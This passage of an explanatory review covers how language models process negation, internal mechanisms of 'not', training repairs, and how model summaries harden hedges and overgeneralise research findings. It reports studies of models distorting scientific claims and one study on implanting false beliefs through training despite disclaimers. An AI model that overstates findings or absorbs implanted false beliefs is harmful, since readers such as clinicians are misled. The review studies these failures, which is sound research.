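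The ambiguity can't explain all of the lower accuracy on negated questions, because accuracy on the other four negated wordings was still well below the 68% to 71% that models scored on plain questions. But the largest Gemma 4 model got essentially every question right, plain or negated, when the wording was "Is it valid to conclude ...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude ...?". Its accuracy on negated questions depends heavily on their phrasing.

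### A test that the newest models have solved

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, wrote logic puzzles in which the meaning of "not" varies. In a simple example, the alarm is on if the backup is not on, and the backup is on if the alarm is not on. Either device could be on, but not both. The answer to "Is the alarm on?" is yes if the alarm only has to be on in one consistent outcome, no if it has to be on in every outcome, and "undetermined" under a third convention, which leaves loops like this one unresolved. Each prompt specifies which of four conventions to use.

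Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every puzzle in the main set correctly. OpenAI's older o4-mini scored between 81% and 100%, depending on the convention, and three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%. Reordering the rules, which doesn't affect the correct answer, changed the open models' answers in 54% to 67% of cases, and Sonnet 5's in 1%. The puzzles in the main set were all equally complex, so the best models might still fail on harder ones.

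Sonnet 5 can evidently follow a "not" through a long chain of rules, yet it repeated its original answer to about 40% of negated questions in the test by Yoon and colleagues. The puzzles give the model every relevant fact, define "not" and have one right answer, unlike the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" The two tests may also have allowed different amounts of reasoning.

Bao and colleagues also found that training can make up for small size, within limits. A Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters solved 18 of 44 new puzzles before training on worked solutions and 40 after. But the training puzzles were written as short stories. When the researchers put the same 44 puzzles in abstract terms, the model solved 30 before training and 28 after.

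Results from an older set of tests agree with those from the logic puzzles. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers reasoning from rules that allow exceptions, reports that models scoring above 90% overall generally handled negation well. Even in that group, however, versions of GPT-4o fell to chance or below on three kinds of negated inference when they had no worked examples.

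### Does reasoning first help?

Prompting models to reason step by step usually improves their handling of negation, though the comparisons don't always isolate the effect of reasoning. The step-by-step prompts in NeQA also contained worked examples, so the improvement may not come from reasoning alone. Bao and colleagues made a closer comparison by telling the open models to work out the value of every statement before answering. On 44 puzzles, accuracy rose from 59% to 82% for Qwen2.5-coder 32B, from 49% to 62% for Llama 3 8B and from 62% to 69% for DeepSeek-R1 32B. DeepSeek-R1 already reasons before it answers, which may be why it gained least. Its seven-point gain is only about three puzzles.

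A model can also reach the right conclusion in its reasoning but not give it as its answer. On puzzles whose correct answer was "undetermined", DeepSeek-R1 reached that conclusion in 80% of its written reasoning but ended with the matching option in only 26%.

For commercial models, the best evidence comes from Elkins and Chun's tests with moral dilemmas. In both of their audits, reasoning more than halved the swing in Grok 4.1's answers between wordings. For Moonshot's Kimi K2, the average swing across seven subject areas, on the same scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.39 in the ordinary version to 0.32 in the "thinking" version, and the swing on legal dilemmas rose from 0.05 to 0.40. Elkins and Chun warn that paired versions of a model may differ in more than reasoning.

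Newer models are not always steadier. In the same audit, GPT-5.2 had an average swing of about 0.41, twice that of GPT-5.1. Small open models averaged 0.81 and commercial ones 0.36, but Elkins and Chun found no significant link between swing and parameter count. They attribute the difference to developers' investment in alignment (training a model to behave as intended), but they inferred that investment from who made the model and didn't measure it.

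A more direct test would put the questions from Yoon and colleagues to Claude Sonnet 5 twice, with reasoning on and off.

### Which kind of resistance?

The evidence best supports the mildest claim, that scores rise with model size but errors remain. How many remain depends on the task. When the prompt contains all the facts and the question has one clear reading, large models do well, and the newest may make no errors on existing tests. When a model has to recall an answer and then avoid giving it, scores also rise with size within a model family, but the newest commercial models still fail often.

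Scores on negation tests stay flat or fall as models get larger mostly in older models without instruction tuning, and on tests that require an immediate answer. This still happens in some recent model families when the question itself contains the negation. Even there, a score can fall because the larger model has more knowledge or interprets the question as rhetorical, so the drop doesn't establish that increasing a model's size makes it worse at handling "not".

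Summarising a clinical note most resembles the tasks that larger models do better, because the note supplies the facts. A large, instruction-tuned model is therefore a sensible default for avoiding polarity errors. But none of these researchers compared model sizes on summaries. The advice also may not apply to hedges, because some newer models overgeneralise more than older ones when they summarise research.

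## What happens inside a model when it reads "not"

When a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", the "not" may have had no effect, or it may have lowered the score of "Madrid" too little to change the answer. In 2026, Zhou et al. and Yoon et al. examined the internals of open models, and both found that the "not" usually does have an effect. They disagree about why that effect is often too weak.

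### How a model adds up an answer

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of a prompt. The model's layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B) add to these numbers in turn, using two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so a head at the end of "The capital of Spain is" can bring in information from "Spain". MLP neurons work on one token's list at a time and add what the model has learned to associate with its contents. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability.

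A model can complete many factual statements by adding up the effects of separate words. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "The Colosseum is in the country of", where "Colosseum" and "country" can independently raise the score of "Italy". "Not" is harder to handle because it can apply to any concept, so it doesn't favour any answer by itself. The model has to combine it with the words it negates.

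Researchers use activation patching to find which components produce the effect of "not". They run a model on two prompts that differ only in the "not", copy a component's output from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. If copying an attention head's output from the run without "not" restores the answer "Madrid", that head carried part of the effect.

### Sensitive to "not" but still wrong

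Zhou and colleagues put 162 questions into four formats each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and the second has "not" in place of "indeed". Each prompt comes with its own answer, here "frog" for the first and "dog" for the second. A model gets the negated prompt right if it scores "dog" above "frog".

Another measure, sensitivity, is the share of pairs where the "not" moved the scores in the right direction by any amount. Suppose "frog" beats "dog" by 5 points on the first prompt and by 1 point on the second. The model's answer to the second prompt is wrong, but the pair still counts towards sensitivity.

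| Model (about 7 billion parameters) | Affirmative prompts correct | Negated prompts correct | Sensitivity | Negated prompts correct, late heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

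Sensitivity is an easy test, since even the smallest shift counts and random shifts would pass half the time. But all six models scored above 95%, so it isn't plausible that they ignore "not".

The last column comes from an experiment on the attention heads in later layers. Zhou and colleagues restricted these heads to the current token and a meaningless marker at the start of the prompt, so they could no longer bring in information from other words. Disabling the heads in this way from layer 17 onwards raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% and left its accuracy on affirmative prompts close to normal. The researchers conclude that some late heads act as shortcuts, raising the score of a word commonly associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", even when the prompt contains "not".

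The shortcuts explain only part of the problem. Disabling the late heads closed between 22% and 41% of the gap between negated and affirmative prompts, depending on the model. These figures slightly overstate the effect, because the researchers tried every layer as a starting point and reported the best result.

### From "not gas" to "solid"

A model could process "an animal that is not an amphibian" in two obvious ways. Under the suppression hypothesis, it raises the scores of all animals and then lowers those of amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it first computes a representation of "not an amphibian", which then raises the scores of suitable answers, such as mammals.

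Zhou and colleagues traced the process in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B:

1. In the early layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the words it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the residual stream at "amphibian" whether the prompt contained a negation.
2. In the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama, other heads bring the combined information to the final token. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers disabled these heads.
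3. In later layers, MLP neurons raise the scores of answers that fit.

The evidence for construction comes mainly from the second step. The researchers converted the output of the middle layers' attention directly into word scores, a technique called the logit lens. This output raised the score of "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". A language model then checked the ten words that each layer raised most and the ten it lowered most. It found a raised word related to the negated phrase for over 80% of prompts, but a lowered word related to the original concept for only a little over 30%.

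The 80% figure is generous, because a single related word in any of nine layers counts, and "solid" often appears near "gas" even without negation. But the researchers counted suppression the same way, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone. Their evidence for the third step is weaker. They inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features that promoted a suitable answer in eight of them. For example, a prompt for operating systems that are not open source activated a feature that promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

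### From "Madrid" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues worked mostly with Gemma 3 12B and used questions like the one about Spain. They first studied only cases where the model switched to a suitable alternative, to find out how negation works when it succeeds.

They patched one route through the prompt at a time and measured how far each patch moved the model's preference back towards its original answer, where 100% is a full return. The direct route from "not" to the final token had almost no effect (1.3%). "Not" most strongly affected the words that specify the kind of answer required, such as "the capital of" (15.1%, in layers 8 to 11). Those words in turn affected the final token in layers 22 to 25 (21.9%), as did the remaining words of the prompt.

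The word "not" shifted the residual stream at the final token in much the same direction whatever the question was. The average similarity between individual shifts and the mean shift was 0.853, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When the researchers subtracted the mean shift, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The final token therefore seems to receive a general signal that the question contains a negation, and later layers still have to produce the alternative answer.

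This result is much weaker outside the Gemma family. Subtracting the shift at layer 24 barely changed how often Llama 3.1 8B gave its original answer (from 19.6% to 19.7%), and for Qwen3.5 9B the rate rose only from 1.1% to 11.6%. Layer 24 wasn't the best choice for either model, but in a follow-up at earlier layers on two of the benchmarks, the rates were still only 21.3% and 11.1%.

In Gemma 3 12B, three things then change:

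- Heads that draw on "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" give "Spain" less weight. In one such head, its share of attention fell from 36.3% to 8.6%.
- Other heads give more weight to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Some MLP neurons favour a particular city, such as "Paris".

Resetting these components (five heads and 256 neurons) to their values from the plain question moved the model's preference 35.2% of the way back to the original answer, compared with about 2% for randomly chosen components. The neurons seem to work largely by suppression, though. Doubling their changes cut the log-probability of the original answer (such as "Madrid") by 8.26 and that of the alternative (such as "Paris") by 1.06, so the alternative gained on the original mainly because the original fell further.

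The neurons also tend to favour the same few candidates whichever answer the question excludes, which would explain why the models often default to those candidates.

When the model wrongly repeated its answer, the same changes occurred but were smaller. The head that cut its attention to words like "Spain" to 8.6% in successful cases cut it only to 17.2% in failures. Yoon and colleagues then artificially strengthened the changes in the failed cases, and the model still repeated its answer 57.6% of the time.

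They also tested whether confident answers are hard to dislodge because the retrieving heads support them more strongly. In all four models, the heads supported the original answer no more in failures than in successes, so the link between confidence and repetition still has no demonstrated cause.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Both groups found that information about "not" reaches the final token through other words. They also found that models both suppress the original answer and promote alternatives, even when their final answer is wrong. The groups differ on two points.

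Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to separate shortcut heads that override a working process, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the process itself, which can be too weak or can favour the answer it should exclude. These explanations may overlap, because a head that keeps drawing on "Spain" despite the "not" could reasonably be called a shortcut head. A direct test would be to disable the late heads in Llama 3.1 8B while it answers the questions from Yoon and colleagues.

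The two analyses also differ on how much the alternative depends on what the question excludes. In the examples from Zhou and colleagues, "not gas" leads to "solid" and "not in Asia" leads to "America", so the model seems to use the meaning of the negated phrase. In the analysis by Yoon and colleagues, the alternative, "Paris", is simply a popular city.

Differences in the prompts could explain much of this. "Gas" and "near the ocean" have natural opposites for a model to construct, but "the capital of Spain" doesn't. There, "not" only rules out one city, so making "Madrid" less likely and falling back on a popular alternative is a reasonable strategy. The models also differ, since Zhou and colleagues used base models and Yoon and colleagues used instruction-tuned ones. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that both groups examined in detail, though in different versions, and subtracting the shared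 direction had the least effect on it.

An experiment on a much smaller model supports only the rough location. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect of negation to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Disabling those heads weakened the model's response to negation on the researchers' own sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside set of 360 pairs. Because the effect changed direction between datasets, the experiment is weak evidence for a dedicated negation circuit.

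### What models learn from text

Shortcut heads could come from learning which words tend to appear together. "Frog" often appears near "amphibian", with or without a "not", so the association helps a model predict text. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) found that models trained on new facts tend to learn such co-occurrences instead of the facts, and that the two are stored in different layers. Resetting the upper layers removed the co-occurrences and helped the models learn the facts. Those experiments didn't test negation, but Zhou and colleagues also found their shortcuts in the middle-to-late layers.

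Zhou and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply at first, then rose and levelled off, although the model was sensitive to "not" from an early stage. This could be because the model learned to associate frogs with amphibians before its response to "not" became strong enough to affect its answers. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar fall and recovery as models grew larger, possibly for the same reason.

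Labelling a text as false doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning its claims. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents with clear disclaimers. The models easily recognised the disclaimers when asked about them, but training could still increase their belief in the false claims. The disclaimers weakened this effect only for egregious falsehoods. When the researchers instead instructed the models to pretend that the claims were true, training no longer implanted the beliefs effectively.

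Negation appears often in books and conversations, so another common explanation, that it is too rare in training text, is wrong if taken literally. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) propose a narrower version, that models haven't seen cases where adding or removing a negation determines whether a passage makes sense. They cite work by Hossain and colleagues, who found that standard tests of language understanding contain few negations, and that deleting them often leaves the right answer unchanged. This version is more plausible, and if it is right, training on examples where negation matters should help.

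### Can a language model learn "not" at all?

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that the problem is deeper than a lack of examples. A rational person's degrees of belief in a statement A and its denial must add up to one:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

A language model divides a total probability of one among all possible strings of words. If any string other than "A" and "not A" has a probability above zero, the probabilities of those two must add up to less than one. In a coherent set of beliefs they would add up to exactly one, so the model's probabilities can't match any such set. Asher and Bhar call the resulting errors "strong hallucinations" and conclude that they are unavoidable. They add that each step in a chain of reasoning has a probability below one, so longer chains are less probable and the model must eventually make a mistake.

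The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong. The probability of a string measures how likely those words are to come next, not how likely they are to be true. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can have a low probability because a text could continue in many other ways. If a model only has to choose between "yes" and "no", the two probabilities can add up to one. Asher and Bhar tested this by giving models a context such as "There was no red car" and asking whether there was a red car. After training on question answering, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) got every question right.

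The argument about long chains has a similar gap. Any long text, including a correct proof, is improbable as a whole, but a model can still produce the proof if the right step is more probable than the alternatives each time. Errors do accumulate if every step carries a fixed risk, but the argument doesn't determine how large that risk is, and the best models made no errors on the logic puzzles from Bao and colleagues. The argument does establish that training a model to predict text doesn't guarantee that it will treat "not" as a logical operator, but it doesn't explain why models fail on one kind of negated question and succeed on another.

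Asher and Bhar's remedy is to handle "not" outside the model. A program takes the model's probability for each affirmative answer and subtracts it from one. Suppose the model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris at 0.80, Toulouse at 0.15 and Marseille at 0.05. For "The capital of France is not", the program scores them 0.20, 0.85 and 0.95, and picks Marseille. (These add up to 2, which is fine, because "not Toulouse" and "not Marseille" are both true.)

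Without the remedy, RoBERTa-large repeated its answer on 1,038 of 2,926 negated prompts. With the remedy it never did, but that result is close to automatic because the program reverses the ranking of the model's top five answers. In a more informative test, on entailment, the remedy raised the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 7B trained only on affirmative examples from 46% to 73% on pairs of sentences with negations.

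The remedy requires no training on negated text, but the program has to work out the scope of each negation. On one dataset, even with perfect labels for the affirmative sentences, accuracy was 85% when the program assumed every negation covered the whole sentence and 94% when it handled scope properly.

### Training models to handle "not"

Most other repairs change the model itself. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) used unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) when a model gives probability p to a wrong word. They showed BERT a sentence such as "Humans have a rational soul", followed by "Humans do not have a rational ...", and penalised it for predicting "soul". On one set of negated facts, the share of prompts where BERT still gave the original answer fell from 21.4% to 11.9%, and its recall of the original facts didn't get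 worse.

Some of the new answers weren't much better. For "Charles Nodier did not die in ...", BERT's top guess changed from "Paris" to "vain", which counts as a success. Accuracy on negated entailment pairs rose from 65% to 74% on a small dataset, but by less than two points on two large ones. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the extensive further training on the large datasets erased what the model had learned about negation.

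Penalising repetition could make summaries less faithful. If a note contains "denies chest pain", a correct summary has to repeat "chest pain" after a negation. A model that has learned to avoid the negated word might leave the symptom out. The training pairs from Hosseini and colleagues reduce this risk, because the first sentence always affirms what the second denies, so the model could learn to compare the two. It would take a test on summaries to find out whether the model learned to do this or only to avoid the negated word.

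Rezaei and Blanco trained BERT and RoBERTa on pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences. In one task, the model predicted whether the next sentence would contain a negation. In the other, it distinguished the real next sentence from a copy with its polarity reversed. On CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negations, the larger RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.3% with both tasks and to 68.0% with the second task alone. The smaller RoBERTa gained nine points from the second task. These results support the idea that models lack informative examples, though the gains are modest.

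Training the larger RoBERTa on both tasks reduced its recall on one set of ordinary facts from 15.5% to 3.7%. It also almost stopped repeating its answers to the negated versions, but it couldn't repeat facts it no longer recalled. Training on the second task alone kept recall at 15.5% and still reduced repetition from 14.3% to 0.4%, so that version is clearly better.

Gains from training can also be narrow. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that models improved after training on their negated sentences but still generalised poorly.

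The most recent repair comes from Yoon and colleagues, who call it Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It amplifies the effect that "not" already has on a model's scores, and amplifies it more when the model was more confident in its original answer. The target scores are:

target = original + β × (negated − original)

Suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 4 points on the plain question and by 1 point on the negated one, so "not" moved the gap by 3 points. ALiT requires an alternative to win by the same 4 points that "Madrid" originally led by. The gap has to move by 8 points instead of 3, so β is 8/3, or about 2.7. ALiT trains the model to match these targets, with a penalty for changing its answers to plain questions.

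They trained Gemma 3 12B on one of their six benchmarks, PopQA, and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a specified alternative, and preference training (DPO) teaches it to prefer that alternative to the original answer.

| Method | Answer change rate, PopQA | Answer change rate, other five | Right kind of answer, other five | Variety of answers, other five | General ability |
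|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.9% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

(Variety is the share of answers other than the most common one. General ability is the average score on four tests covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics and following instructions.)

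All four methods made the model change its answer far more often, and none reduced its general ability much. Scores fell by about 0.4 points with ALiT and only 0.1 with unlikelihood training. The methods did more harm to the answers themselves. After unlikelihood or preference training, over 40% of the changed answers on the other five benchmarks were of the wrong kind, such as something other than a city when a city was called for. Supervised fine-tuning kept the right kind of answer but made the model rely on a few stock alternatives. ALiT largely avoided both problems, so it is the best of the four for this task.

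ALiT didn't stop the model from relying on the answers it gives most often. When the original answer was also the most common answer to negated questions, the answer change rate rose only from 34.2% to 40.2%, compared with a rise from 53.2% to 67.1% when it wasn't. (Both final rates are well below the overall ones in the table, so the researchers presumably averaged them differently.) Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate in the first case from 34.2% to 18.8%.

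## How hedges and limits are lost when models summarise research

Training a model to respond to "not" wouldn't necessarily teach it to preserve "may". A summary either keeps the polarity of its source or reverses it, but certainty comes in degrees, so a summary can also make a claim somewhat stronger or weaker. An invented finding in three versions shows two ways this can happen:

| Version | Certainty | Who it covers |
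|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce the risk of stroke | Possible | Patients in general |
| The drug reduced the risk of stroke in this sample | Fact | The patients in the study |
| The drug reduces the risk of stroke | Fact | Patients in general |

Changing "the drug may reduce" to "the drug reduces" is modality hardening, because it presents a possibility as a fact. "The drug reduced" has no hedge, but it states a fact only about the people in the study, and a summary that changes it to "reduces" loses that limit. Either way, the reader is told that the drug works in general, which the source didn't establish.

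### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

The main evidence on lost limits comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them of abstracts from leading journals and 600 of full medical articles. Two specialists then labelled the conclusions of every source and summary. A conclusion counted as broad if it contained any of these:

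- an unquantified claim about a whole group, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation.

For example, one abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a type of early heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. A ChatGPT summary changed this to "does not significantly increase".

The models received one of three prompts. The first simply asked for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table gives the number of broad conclusions for 100 abstracts from medical journals. A dash means Peters and Chin-Yee report no result for that prompt.

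| Source of the text | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
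| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Subtracting the 20 broad conclusions in the originals gives the net number that each model added. By that measure, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The Claude models added the fewest, and none of them differed significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts contained, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that its summaries were faithful.

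Newer models mostly did worse. The count rises with each version of Claude and LLaMA, and in the GPT family it rises until ChatGPT-4o and then falls with ChatGPT-4.5. But the comparison is imperfect, because the figures for the older models come from a programming interface with known settings, while those for most of the newer ones come from public websites with undisclosed settings.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This is a ratio of odds, so the ratio of frequencies is smaller. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 55% of the models' would. The figure also averages across models whose ratios ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo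 to 29 for DeepSeek, and it doesn't include Claude.

The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the model almost always picks the most probable one.

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds that a summary would overgeneralise, compared with the simple prompt, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they didn't test that explanation. The prompt also mentioned only inaccuracies, and a model might not treat a broader claim as inaccurate. That could explain why the instruction didn't reduce overgeneralisation, but not why it increased it.

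### When a broad claim is fair

Some broad claims are justified. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is unquantified and in the present tense, and many trials support it. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such statements are sometimes necessary. They measured agreement between summaries and their sources, and didn't judge whether any particular conclusion had enough evidence. A summary of one trial is unfaithful if it claims more than the trial did, even if the claim is true.

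Scientists also write broad conclusions themselves, in 88 of the 100 original abstracts from general science journals and 20 of the 100 from medical journals. With the simple prompt, the four older models each produced between 83 and 91 broad conclusions for the general science abstracts, so they hardly changed the total. Almost all of the increase came from the medical abstracts, the only ones on which Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models. Leading medical journals commonly prefer the past tense, so part of the measured increase may come from models not following that convention.

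Tense is also an imperfect sign of how widely a finding applies. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people and two chatbots rated on a five-point scale how widely 18 findings applied when worded in different ways. Claims in the past tense scored an average of 0.36 points lower than unquantified claims in the present tense. Psychologists and biomedical researchers reacted to the difference more strongly than laypeople, who still thought that past-tense findings applied widely. One respondent pointed out that the past tense could suggest that a treatment had stopped working.

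Other changes are harder to excuse. One trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at either of two once-weekly doses. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, and added the word "safe", which doesn't appear in the trial's conclusion.

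The comparison with experts doesn't show whether models are worse than people in general. Specialists write *NEJM Journal Watch* for other specialists, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers and marketing departments have stronger reasons to exaggerate.

### Stronger wording in newer models

The closest thing to a replication on models from 2026 comes from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, who measured certainty instead of breadth. They gave models 397 research findings, each one sentence long, and asked for either a paraphrase or a sentence suitable for *The New York Times*. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which text was more confident, the original or the rewrite, without knowing which was which. These are the results for the newspaper sentences:

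| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The Claude and Gemini models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, while the two larger GPT-5.4 models did the opposite. Larger Claude models raised it less often, but the larger Gemini model was no better than the smaller one.

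Most of the changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the clear changes, the total fell to between 4% and 16% for the five models they analysed this way. People who made the same comparisons agreed only weakly with each other, but the judge matched their average view better than a typical person did.

Newspaper style explains only some of the changes. By the same measure, human-written news reports of these findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, though the journalists may have had more context and different goals. The models also changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of findings when asked only to paraphrase them.

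Belem and colleagues then had five models paraphrase whole abstracts or summarise them in one sentence. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims, and it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. This imbalance was greatest for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the good record of Claude models in 2025 doesn't extend to every Claude model and task. These figures are less reliable than those for single sentences, because the researchers haven't fully checked the judge against human judgements on longer texts.

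The two groups got different results for temperature. Belem and colleagues found that setting it to 0 increased the distortion in every model, mostly by raising certainty. Both results could be right, because the groups used different models and measures, but users can't rely on a low temperature to fix the problem.

Belem and colleagues got better results with a more specific prompt, which told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. The share of outputs with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42% for newspaper sentences and from 51% to 40% for paraphrases. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common, which removes the overall bias towards confidence but doesn't help a reader whose summary is one of the 40% that changed.

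Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% of them expressed more certainty after one round and 40% did after five. In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". A clinical note that is summarised several times could lose its hedges in the same way.

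### Overconfidence in the abstract

A faithful summary can still be overconfident if it is based on an overconfident abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to assess about 34,000 articles. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each article's abstract, discussion and conclusion claimed the main result. In six of eight journals, the discussion had the lowest average score. The three sections scored about the same in the humanities and social science journals.

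Thelwall warns that models may pick up too much confidence from abstracts, because paywalls often prevent them from using the full text of an article. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, since every prompt contained the whole article.

The study also used only one model and eight journals from one publisher, and excluded more than half of the articles because a section or score was missing. It didn't compare the model's ratings with human ratings, because Thelwall was interested in how a model would interpret the text.

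If the pattern holds more widely, tests that compare summaries with abstracts underestimate how much caution is lost overall. Authors may already have left some of the discussion's qualifications out of the abstract, and a model can then drop more.

### Misreading, compression or habit

Models might strengthen claims because they misread words like "might". Hasan and colleagues tested this directly in July 2026 with their questions about probability words. Across 29 models, with plain and negated questions combined, accuracy was 74% on whether "probably" implies "might", which it does, but only 45% on whether "might" implies "probably", which it doesn't.

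Accuracy was even lower, at 43%, on questions about whether two probable events will probably both happen. They may not, because if two independent events each have a 60% chance, the chance of both is 36%. A model could make this mistake in a summary by merging two hedged findings into one.

The form of the negation also affected accuracy across the whole group, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". Models may take the "not" questions as requests for agreement, so the gap isn't good evidence that they misunderstand "might" or "probably".

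These averages also include many small models that mostly gave the same answer whatever the question. On plain questions, the largest Gemma 4 model rejected 98% of the invalid inferences, and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 87%. Opus 4.7 still raised the certainty of 32% of findings when it rewrote them for a newspaper. Misreading is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the strongest models raise certainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected only 65% and may misread more often.

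Models lose hedges and limits partly because they are shortening the text. Cutting "may" or "in this sample" shortens a sentence and usually leaves it grammatical. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to make a claim sound more certain. But several models also did this in about 45% to 55% of the rewritten newspaper sentences that were within one word of the original length.

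*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarising Japanese YouTube videos about medicine tended to remove conversational hedges while slightly increasing formal ones. Saving space wouldn't explain the added formal hedges, so the summaries probably also reflect a bias towards a certain style.

Some models recommend confident wording when asked how to report a result. Peters and colleagues asked people and chatbots how best to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its responses, compared with 6% of the people who made a choice. Most people (64%) preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". One ChatGPT-5 response gave the reason that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts. However, DeepSeek chose the unhedged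 version only 4% of the time, even though an earlier DeepSeek model was among those that overgeneralised most. The wording a model recommends may therefore not reliably predict the wording it uses.

A confident style could come from the training texts or from later training on human ratings. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models inherit the habit of overgeneralising from scientists, who also tend to do it. The article's other explanation is that human raters prefer answers that sound helpful and widely applicable.

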